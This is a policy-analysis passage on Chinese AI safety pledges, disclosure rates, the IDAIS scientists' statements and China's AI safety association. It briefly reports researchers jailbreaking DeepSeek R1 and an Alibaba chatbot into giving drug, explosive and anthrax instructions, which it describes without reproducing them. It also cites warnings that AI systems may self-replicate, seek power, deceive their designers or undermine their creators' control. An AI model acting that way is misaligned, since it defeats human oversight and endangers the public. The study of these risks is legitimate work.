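Singer saw the pledge as evidence of "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers on the need for safeguards. He argued that China often launches a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international one, because policies with Chinese roots have more legitimacy at home. In 2023, for instance, Beijing announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. On this view, the December pledge was a step toward more Chinese companies signing at the Paris summit, the successor to Seoul.

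Two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI, did, but the other fourteen companies that were new to such promises in December 2024 did not. Singer correctly predicted the direction but overestimated how far the companies would go.

Singer's argument about regulation may prove more important. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the Alliance, led by officials from the academy, made recommendations and drew up an industry self-discipline pledge. He says these laid the foundation for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which took effect in 2022 and 2023. If the pattern holds, the December pledge could help forecast what the government will later require, even if none of the companies meant it. Rules requiring tests for dangerous capabilities had not appeared by October 2026, but the earlier rules also took two or three years.

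The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, argued in 2025 that Western analysts had misread the pledge and that its signers understood *anquan* mainly as political security. Its main evidence is a technical standard for generative AI services that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. The standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the signers would have known about it, and ten of the seventeen companies contributed to it.

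Under the standard, a developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The developer must also guard against 31 kinds of risk. Some would be familiar to a Western safety team, but the first on the list are violations of "core socialist values", such as "undermining national unity". A body involved in drafting the standard helped to write a set of sample questions, which show how broadly officials interpret these phrases. According to the China Media Project, in the samples advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and negative foreign opinion of China counts as a possible risk to national security.

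The researchers then questioned three chatbots approved for use in China, all made by companies that had signed the pledge: Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1. They asked in English, "can you recommend any Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs?" Under the sample questions, efforts to preserve Uyghur culture count as undermining national unity.

GLM-4.5 and R1 gave stock answers about the government's work to protect the culture of every ethnic group and named no programs. Qwen3 recommended some programs, but it favored government-sponsored ones and added a reminder about national unity. The researchers also asked Zhipu's model a sample question about Taiwan's democratization, and it replied that there was no such process. They used R1 through an outside provider, OpenRouter, so DeepSeek had probably trained R1's answer into the model rather than just adding a filter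 to its own website.

The test put only a couple of questions to three chatbots, but its result is believable because political filtering is a condition of registration. A laboratory must filter political content whether or not it fears catastrophe, so the filtering does not help an observer judge its sincerity.

The standard is better evidence because it shows where companies have to spend money and staff. A safety team that must refresh a bank of 2,000 questions every month has less time for tests that nobody requires. But that does not establish what the signers meant by the pledge. Two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Singer also contributed to the standard, so people who work on political controls can evidently also be interested in other dangers. And when the academy asked for reports on the pledge, it chose two American documents about catastrophic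 risk as models.

The academy's testing also suggests that both concerns are present. Its evaluations cover gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", and one of its benchmarks apparently checks whether a model asks for rights of its own. The pledge mentions neither core socialist values nor biological weapons, so both readings depend on evidence from outside the text.

Researchers at the China Media Project later ran a test that bears more directly on catastrophic risk. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that simple jailbreaks, or tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, made DeepSeek's R1 and an Alibaba chatbot give instructions for producing illegal drugs, explosives and anthrax. OpenAI had long since blocked the method the researchers used on Alibaba's model, and closed their accounts after a single attempt. The researchers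 described the instructions as accurate, though that is hard for a non-specialist to judge. Even so, the results are uncomfortable for the signers, whose chatbots resisted a harmless request for Uyghur cultural programs more firmly than a disguised request for help with a weapon.

According to the same article, DeepSeek reported in its technical papers that jailbreaks succeeded up to three times as often on its model as on comparable ones from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate risk control system dealt with the problem. Publishing that number had no obvious commercial benefit for the company, so it is better evidence of sincerity than signing the pledge. Such disclosures seem to be rare.

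### SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases

In October 2026, the American research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of how often Chinese developers disclose safety results. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express. It found published safety results specific to the model for 31 of them (3.6%). Nine models (1.1%) had such results at or before launch, and the other 22 had them only afterward. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The remaining 13 may have had some safety disclosure that fell short of the firm's definition of a safety result.

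SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports, and counted only specific results for a named model on topics such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that a result could be a number or a substantive conclusion. SemiAnalysis did not count general statements that a company had trained its model to be safe or had evaluated it.

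Seven of the nine developers had signed the Alliance's pledge. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu are listed under recognizable names. MiniMax is listed as Shanghai Xiyu, and ByteDance signed through Volcano Engine, its cloud computing business. DeepSeek appears on the English list as "DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name. Moonshot and StepFun are not on the list.

The 3.6% figure is not the rate at which these companies kept their pledge, because the count starts in 2021 and they made the pledge in December 2024. The totals that Reuters reported also combine the seven signers with Moonshot and StepFun. Comparing the two groups before and after the pledge would show whether signing changed anything. That comparison would need care because the companies name and number their models differently, which is why SemiAnalysis warned against ranking them by their percentages.

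The transparency commitment is also looser than SemiAnalysis's definition. DeepSeek has published a general account of how it builds its models. Arab48 reports that in this account DeepSeek says it evaluates safety, stages attacks on its own models and is developing internal systems for managing risk, and admits that its models can produce false information. DeepSeek could argue that this satisfies the pledge, since it has described its safety measures and warned users about a limitation, but the account would not add to SemiAnalysis's count.

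Smaller variants also make the percentage look worse, because developers often release one model in many sizes and versions, and SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship's results to its siblings. Of the 857 releases, 116 were research models and the rest were products. If each family hypothetically contained ten releases, there would be about 86 families. If developers needed to test only the strongest model in each family, the 31 results would cover at most 36% of families, and the nine available at launch would cover at most about 10%. The average family would need almost 28 members for variants to explain the whole shortfall. Counting variants separately accounts for much of the low percentage, but probably not all of it.

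Private tests are a larger gap. For example, the tests for dangerous abilities that Zhipu described to the Future of Life Institute do not count unless the company publishes the results. SemiAnalysis cautioned that finding no disclosure does not prove that nobody ran a test. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that it was unclear whether DeepSeek had tested its V3.2 model for safety before releasing it. Transformer thought the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but pointed out that a developer cannot take back an open-weight model that later proves dangerous.

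SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but counting every small variant since 2021 would lower their percentages too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a partial substitute. Its reviewers praised Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior and autonomous AI research ability, and credited OpenAI with strong external testing. This shows that the leading American laboratories disclose more about their best models, but not how much more.

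SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three main catastrophic dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. This is more damaging than the 3.6% figure, because it concerns the strongest models and does not depend on how many variants a company releases. But this standard is stricter than the pledge, and a company that published tests for two of the three dangers would still fail it.

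### What the pledge cost and what the signers did later

Signing required little new work from the companies, partly because Chinese law already required some of what they promised. A company that maintains a bank of test questions to win the regulator's approval already needs staff for that work, so it can point to a safety team and a testing program without hiring anyone new. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported in December 2025 that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had commended several practices that Chinese regulations require. The reviewers thought that binding rules on labeling AI content and reporting incidents, together with voluntary national standards, made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some measures. The credit for this belongs mostly to the government, because the companies had little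 choice.

According to the same review, three signers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, had no public safety framework a year after the pledge. The Alliance's text did not commit them to publishing one, but all three had promised to define risk baselines and disclose their safety governance. A company that had defined its baselines and wanted to disclose its governance could have combined the two into a short framework.

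Zhipu did more in the summer of 2026. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety*, an August article in the newsletter Inferential Gap, described Zhipu's billion-dollar bet on interpretability and its staged release of GLM-5.3. The newsletter ranked both among the most significant steps any Chinese developer had taken on frontier safety. A few months earlier, Zhipu had listed no research on longer-term safety. Money spent on interpretability is at least partly a sunk cost, and a company that stages a release gives up some early users, so both steps are stronger signals than signing the 2024 pledge. The interpretability research may also pay for itself if it produces better models.

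Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that by October 2026 ByteDance had set up a new safety department and Moonshot had limited the use of its Kimi models for cyber attacks. Moonshot never signed the Alliance's pledge. More capable models and a series of security incidents involving AI agents probably explain this burst of activity better than the 2024 pledge does.

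## Chinese scientists' statements in the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint statements that go well beyond what Chinese companies promised at Seoul or through the Alliance. The signers have called for limits on what any AI system may do, government registration of powerful models, and ways for states to check each other's claims. Few signers run a company and none runs a government, so they were mostly asking others to act. The statements show what some well-connected Chinese scientists will say in public, but it is harder to tell how much they reveal about the Chinese state.

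### Who takes part

The best-known statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists started the series in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The first meeting was near Oxford, and later ones were in Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024, Shanghai in July 2025 and London in April 2026. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, now hosts the meetings with partners. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the partners in Shanghai were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean.

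Western participants have included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, several professors of AI governance and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. The Chinese participants are university scientists, policy scholars with government ties, directors of research institutes and a few company executives. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's guide for organizers, *International AI Safety Dialogues*, likens such meetings to "track II" diplomacy, in which participants do not officially represent their governments.

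### What the scientists asked for

At the first meeting, the signers warned that future AI systems might escape human control and called for coordinated action on research and governance. The Chinese founders spoke more mildly to the press than their Western colleagues. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, his research center at Berkeley, Russell argued that developers who could not show their approach was safe should not build or deploy their systems, "full stop". Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research, and Yao for working together "as a global community".

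Five months later in Beijing, the scientists agreed on something more specific. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed that no AI system should cross any of these red lines:

- Copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help.
- Taking actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- Substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
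- Carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave room for argument, and the signers acknowledged that the red lines still had to be turned into tests. They were firmer about enforcement, saying that governments should immediately require registration of models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and that developers should have to prove their systems will not cross the lines. They also said that a country's access to global markets should depend on whether its rules pass an international audit, and called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

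The Venice proposals dealt mainly with how to make such rules work between states. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for emergency preparedness agreements under which national authorities would register models, report incidents and plan for disasters together. A developer whose model passed an early-warning threshold, meaning that it might be close to a red line, would have to submit a safety case. The statement defined this as a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the system's design was safe. Independent auditors would examine the developer's claims, and states could require expert approval before any further training.

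The signers in Venice also wanted governments and philanthropists to fund research on verification. They hoped that audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips would eventually let one state check another's safety claims, including its declarations of large training runs. Beijing would find this the hardest part of the Dialogues to accept because it would open Chinese computing facilities to some form of foreign scrutiny, and Washington would face the same difficulty.

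In Shanghai, the scientists warned that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked governments to require safety evaluations before and after release, and the international community to agree on red lines for AI behavior that outsiders could verify. They also called for research on building safety into systems from the start instead of adding safeguards afterward.

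The London signers focused on misuse by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. They predicted that within a year, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that had previously required a state's resources. They asked governments and developers to set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities, which would trigger testing and delayed release, and to write these thresholds into a legal compact rather than rely on voluntary promises alone. They also called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the statement in English and Chinese.

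Governments agree relatively easily about terrorists, and the signers did not ask states to limit their own cyberattacks. But delaying releases would be costly for Chinese companies, many of which publish open-weight models, and the signers considered delay particularly important for such models.

### The Chinese signers and their access to leaders

A small group of Chinese scholars appears repeatedly on the lists of signatories. The table covers the first four meetings. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also signed in London.

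| Signer | Position | Statements signed |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, former president of Baidu | Oxford, Beijing, Shanghai |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
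| Fu Ying | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Zhang HongJiang | Founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |

Several of the Chinese participants can reach senior officials. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, which called for AI to always remain under human control. Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance and has briefed the UN Security Council. Fu, a career diplomat, now leads a Tsinghua center that holds long-running talks on AI with American think tanks.

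Yao has the most prestige. He is China's only Turing Award winner, and his undergraduate program has trained founders of several leading Chinese start-ups. In June 2024 Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. The following month, at a government-backed conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

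Other signers work for bodies close to the government. Two from the Shanghai meeting, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at CAICT, the ministry academy that tests Chinese models and oversaw the Alliance's 2024 pledge. Wei directs CAICT's AI institute and chairs a working group of the Alliance.

### What signing could cost

Signing does not seem to have harmed the Chinese scientists' careers. Yao received the letter from Xi three months after he signed the Beijing red lines, and he and Zhang were still at Tsinghua when they signed in London two years later. Their institutes publicized the London statement. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), an announcement from Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS, repeated the warning about losing control of autonomous systems.

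The general message was also safe for Chinese scientists to express, because a Chinese diplomat had already done so before the Dialogues began. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements compiled by an American research nonprofit, quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations. In July 2023, three months before the first Dialogue, he told the Security Council that the world must ensure "that mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments".

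The detailed proposals were riskier to sign than the general warning, because international audits, safety checks between states and limits on open weights all went further than Chinese officials had gone. Officials probably preferred the view of Fu Ying, who argued against Bengio in a February 2025 newspaper article that open-source models could be safer because outsiders can find their flaws. The London statement is closer to Bengio's position, so it is better evidence than a call for human control would be that Yao and Zhang mean what they sign. Officials may not have minded, since they could expect that the proposals would not be adopted.

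### Tolerance and endorsement

The statements are very unlikely to have appeared against the government's wishes. The scientists at the Beijing meeting presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials the day after drafting them, and the organizers reported that the officials were enthusiastic. The scientists met senior officials again after the Shanghai meeting. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks*, summarizing a Financial Times report, took the officials' attendance in Beijing as a sign of tacit government support.

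Tacit support can mean little more than permission, and a government that wants to seem responsible has a reason to permit such meetings whatever it thinks of the danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an American official sees a 30% chance that Beijing is serious about catastrophic risk. He thinks that 95% of serious governments and 85% of unserious ones would let scientists sign. The signatures would then raise his estimate only to about 32%. A ban on the meetings would change it far more, lowering it to about 12.5%.

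Endorsement would mean that officials adopted the proposals as their own and accepted some of the burden. China has not done this with the more demanding proposals. Its registration system covers public generative AI services, but no rule requires developers to prove that a model stays within the Beijing red lines.

### Sincere scientists or a free channel for the state

In Singer and colleagues' account, the leading signers are sincerely worried about AI but lack the power to make a ministry or a company follow the statements. They trace concern about catastrophic AI among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s, well before it offered any diplomatic advantage. They also think the group is a minority in policy circles focused mainly on growth and competitiveness, and that the government supports its international work largely because China wants a place in global discussions.

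A skeptic can accept that the scientists are sincere and still think the state uses them. Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, and they keep research priorities in line with national goals. The state gains a reputation for caution when famous scientists sign the statements, yet it remains free to ignore them. It may also learn what Western researchers fear and which restraints they would accept. American companies had the strongest models, so a limit on the most capable systems would have bound them first. A government looking for a channel to Western researchers would have good reason to choose scientists who are sincerely frightened, because they are more persuasive than officials reciting a position.

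In the Beijing, Venice and London statements, the signers did not criticize any Chinese company or policy, which fits the skeptical account. They did not name any American ones either, and scientists trying to reach both governments would have good reason to avoid blaming either. But Chinese scientists who wanted to accuse Beijing of recklessness probably couldn't do so in a joint statement, and outsiders never see the drafts that someone refused to sign.

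The strongest evidence that the signers are sincere is work they did not need to do for appearances. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, some of whose researchers signed in Venice and Shanghai, published a framework for severe risks with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework's red lines include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception. The laboratory also tested 18 leading models against them, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The testing took staff time and computing power and produced results that other researchers can criticize. But the laboratory cannot stop a company from releasing a model that fails its tests.

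### Whether the proposals reached official texts

The clearest traces of these statements are in a document that the China AI Safety and Development Association presented in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Several signers helped to create the association.

| Scientists' statements | Association's launch document |
|---|---|
| "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" (Venice) | "establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" |
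| "early-warning thresholds" for models near a red line (Venice) | "early warning thresholds" for potentially catastrophic systems |
| "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" (Beijing) | "able to curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" |
| At least a third of AI research budgets for safety (Beijing) | More investment in safety, with no figure |
| Mandatory registration above a threshold (Beijing) | Not included |
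| Safety cases and independent audits (Venice) | Not included |

The similarities are too close to be accidental, and the Chinese version is even closer to the Beijing statement, because it uses the word for "distribution" where the English has "proliferation". But Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's in Shanghai hosted the event, so the scientists were partly repeating their own words. The ideas that carried over are ones a government can support without giving anything up, while those left out would have burdened developers or the state.

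Evidence that the scientists' ideas reached Xi is weaker. In April 2025 the Politburo, a body of about two dozen top party officials, held a study session on AI. According to the official summary, Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. His remarks resemble the emergency preparedness that the scientists had proposed in Venice, and Singer and colleagues think they may reflect the group's influence. But officials use similar language about floods and epidemics, and the party had already called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, before the Venice meeting.

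Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, the expert who briefed the Politburo, did not sign any of the first four statements. Three months after the briefing, he warned in Shanghai that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI noted that he had not previously spoken in public about such dangers. Whether the worry had spread to him from Yao's circle or he had reached it independently, a scientist with direct access to the leadership now held it. Outsiders don't know whether he raised it in the briefing.

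The day before that conference opened, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member. According to the official account, Chen promised to coordinate development with safety. The account does not identify the dangers they discussed.

Scientists and officials can also mean different things by similar phrases. The Venice signers called AI safety a global public good. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang used nearly the same phrase for AI itself, in a speech about sharing the technology with poorer countries. An initiative that China Daily reported in April 2026 made safety a "bottom-line requirement" and called for keeping AI under human control, but the risks it highlighted included privacy leaks, false information and model manipulation. Officials have adopted the scientists' general concern about safety far more readily than their red lines.

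### Other statements and the companies that signed

Some of the same scientists have contributed to other work on AI safety. Zeng and other Chinese academics signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yao and Xue co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks. Zeng and Zhang HongJiang contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) included participants from Huawei and Ant Group as well as Tsinghua. Agreeing on research topics is much easier than agreeing on limits on AI, and the companies gave up nothing by sending people.

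Chinese and American experts have also worked on narrower problems. In 2026 NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued a joint statement calling for stronger biosecurity as AI and biotechnology converge. Because their unofficial dialogue had a limited subject and identifiable counterparts, any follow-up is easier to trace than follow-up to a call for worldwide red lines.

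Company heads have signed less often than professors. In Beijing the signers included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, and Tian Tian, the chief executive of RealAI, an AI security company that benefits when customers worry about AI. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, met the scientists there, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but is not on the list of signers. Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice, and a co-founder of StepFun signed in Shanghai. No one on the first four lists of signers represented DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot.

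Zhang Peng's signature deserves more scrutiny than Yao's because he can carry out part of what he asked for. In March 2024 he called for developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. Zhipu's safety center has a little over ten technical employees, which would be a third of the company's technical staff only if that staff numbered about thirty or forty. Staff numbers are a crude substitute for spending, and Zhipu's later investment in interpretability may have raised the share. Still, by June 2026 the company had not published the red lines it promised in Seoul two months after the Beijing meeting. Zhang also signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

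### How Western signers compare

Western scientists cannot bind their governments any more than Chinese scientists can, and Bowman's signatures did not commit Anthropic. Bengio and Hinton have warned about loss of control for years, but Hinton's signature was a poor guide to American policy. The 2023 American executive order on AI required developers to report their largest training runs to the government, which was close to the registration that the Beijing signers wanted. President Trump rescinded it within hours of taking office in January 2025.

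Western scientists do have more ways to show that they mean what they say. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, although at 75 he had less to lose than a younger researcher. Many Western scientists also publicly accuse their own governments of negligence. Yao cannot criticize Beijing as safely, so the lack of such criticism from him is weak evidence about his views.

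In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the Tsinghua scholar Dong argues that trust should rest less on unproven goodwill and more on "mechanisms that leave deception harder and more costly". She wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out which capabilities to test and how independent checkers could test them without seeing a model's weights or trade secrets. Governments would still have to give the checkers access.

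## The China AI Safety and Development Association

Some governments have created AI safety institutes, which can do part of the independent checking Dong wants. These state-backed organizations study and test advanced models, in some countries with a focus on catastrophic risk. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, followed in February 2025. Its members have used it mainly to meet foreign experts, and they test models under their own names.

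### Why China had no institute in 2024

The British institute, for example, set out to learn whether large language models make it easier for novices to launch cyber attacks. Such work requires developers to let outsiders examine their models, and it benefits from cooperation between governments. The British and American institutes have jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

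At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to connect their institutes. The resulting network first met in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting, but China was not a member.

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, reported observers' private guesses. Chinese ministries may have moved slowly because they had no precedent for this kind of body. The organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

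China had enough qualified people for a national AI safety institute and, if anything, too many candidates for the role. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had listed Chinese organizations that already did parts of such an institute's work. Singer and colleagues describe how rival groups seemed to bid for the role after party leaders called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared purporting to represent a national one. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Months then passed without an official announcement.

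### The launch in Paris

The association's website was online by 6 February 2025, only in English and with several dead links. The public launch followed on 11 February, when Yao's institute and Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) hosted their side event at the Paris summit. The organizers' account, I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), reports that more than 150 people registered on site and over 140,000 watched online.

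The speakers had very different concerns. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued that powerful AI systems should pass strict safety evaluations before deployment, as new drugs do. The director of a laboratory under China's industry ministry talked about AI in farming, industry and health care. Xue described the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent the Chinese side in dialogue with the other institutes.

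The association has eight members. Two are universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Four are research institutions: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The other two, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, work under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues found the Center the most surprising member because it had little connection to AI. It coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the semiconductor industry association, and offers testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that the Center may be there to provide administrative support, or to argue for development against the members who worry about safety.

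No commercial AI developer belongs to the association. Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is not a member either, although Zeng is one of the association's experts.

Singer and colleagues credit the association mainly to Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng, who saw an opening when Britain and the United States founded their institutes. Fu does not appear on its website, but she promoted the association in Paris and in a newspaper article, where she wrote that it had government support. An official first confirmed this in public five months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government", which is a weaker claim than that the government had set it up.

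### What the Chinese name implies

The association's Chinese name translates as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network (*wangluo*, "network"). Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events in Paris, considered "network" the more accurate word and described a loose grouping without a secretariat or executive body. It interpreted this structure as a sign that Chinese research institutions lacked a common leader on safety and that the government had not settled on an approach.

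Singer and colleagues see some political sense in using a network, which let the government promote several institutes and decide later instead of choosing one and rejecting the others. Canada, France and India had also spread the role across existing institutions, so the structure alone doesn't prove that Beijing was half-hearted.

The English name also puts safety before development, while the Chinese name puts development first. Chinese officials often speak of balancing development and security, so the Chinese order is conventional. But the difference suggests that the founders expected foreigners to care more about safety than their domestic audience would.

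### Staff, money and access to models

| | Britain's institute | China's association |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government body | Network of eight existing institutions |
| Staff | More than 100 full-time | No dedicated staff |
| Budget | £50 million a year (about $68 million) | None of its own |
| Testing | Tests models itself, sometimes with the American institute | Leaves testing to its members |
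| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | No known arrangement |

Singer and colleagues gave the British figures in June 2025, and the Chinese association still had no staff or budget that October. In July 2026 its organizers still described it as a "collaborative network".

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) put the value of China's core AI industries in 2025 at over 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $175 billion. An institute with the same budget as Britain's would cost about 0.04% of that.

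Britain's advantage in legal power is smaller than its advantage in staff. No law obliged the developers who promised access at Bletchley to provide it, and most of them were slow to do so. The Chinese body best equipped to test models is probably the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains large models and so has the engineers and computing systems that testing requires. But Paul Triolo, writing in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found little public evidence that it could legally demand unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu. He also saw no evidence that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. Companies might also be reluctant to cooperate because the laboratory competes with them.

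### A seat abroad, or the start of something larger

The association's design and launch support Singer and colleagues' view that officials probably backed it mainly to gain a place in global discussions. Its stated role is to represent China abroad, it launched in France, and it had a website for foreigners before it had one in Chinese. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation in Paris saw the institutes' network as an effort to standardize model testing within the West and create de facto rules without China. Even a government with no fear of catastrophe would want a say in tests that might later determine where Chinese models can be sold.

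The founding document gives some reason to think that the founders, at least, wanted more. It calls for action on AI systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had launched their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that people might lose control of advanced AI, so China did not need such language to look respectable. But the Chinese text is weaker than the English. The English version calls on the world to "set early warning thresholds" for these systems, while the Chinese one asks only for early warning. That is a much vaguer request, because it doesn't include a line that outsiders could see a model cross.

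*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers in October 2025 by the same researchers as the Carnegie study, leaves open whether the association signals a serious national commitment or is "mostly talk", and suggests it could be "a kernel of important things to come". It says the association had taken little substantive action and was more of an engagement platform than the supervision system that party leaders had called for in 2024. It cites the safety tests at member institutions as a hopeful sign, but says a larger domestic role for the association would be stronger evidence that China's leaders are worried about frontier AI.

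Sincere concern and cheap talk can coexist in the association, because its founders and the officials who backed them may have wanted different things. A founder who fears human extinction and an official who wants influence in international discussions would both support a low-cost network that sends scientists to conferences. They would disagree once the network asked for the right to delay a Chinese company's model.

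### What the association has done since

The association's largest public event in its first year was a three-hour session at the July 2025 World AI Conference, the conference's first main session to focus on safety. At the session, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His warning was more specific than those officials usually give.

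The session also produced a revised version of the Alliance's December 2024 pledge. Concordia AI reported that five companies, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE, had joined the original seventeen. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. Both reports could be true if the organizers kept the old names on their list without asking everyone to sign again, though that is a guess.

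The revision made the pledge broader but vaguer. Signers now promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields," assess abuse in high-risk situations, and take part in international dialogue on AI safety, but the new text dropped references to AI agents and robots. The organizers published short summaries of 43 practices for carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to show what any particular company was doing.

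In March 2026 some of the association's experts met the Safe AI Forum, the nonprofit behind the Dialogues, at Tsinghua. I-AIIG (2026) reported that the forum presented research on international agreements to limit extreme risks and on ways to verify compliance. A research meeting does not commit anyone to such verification.

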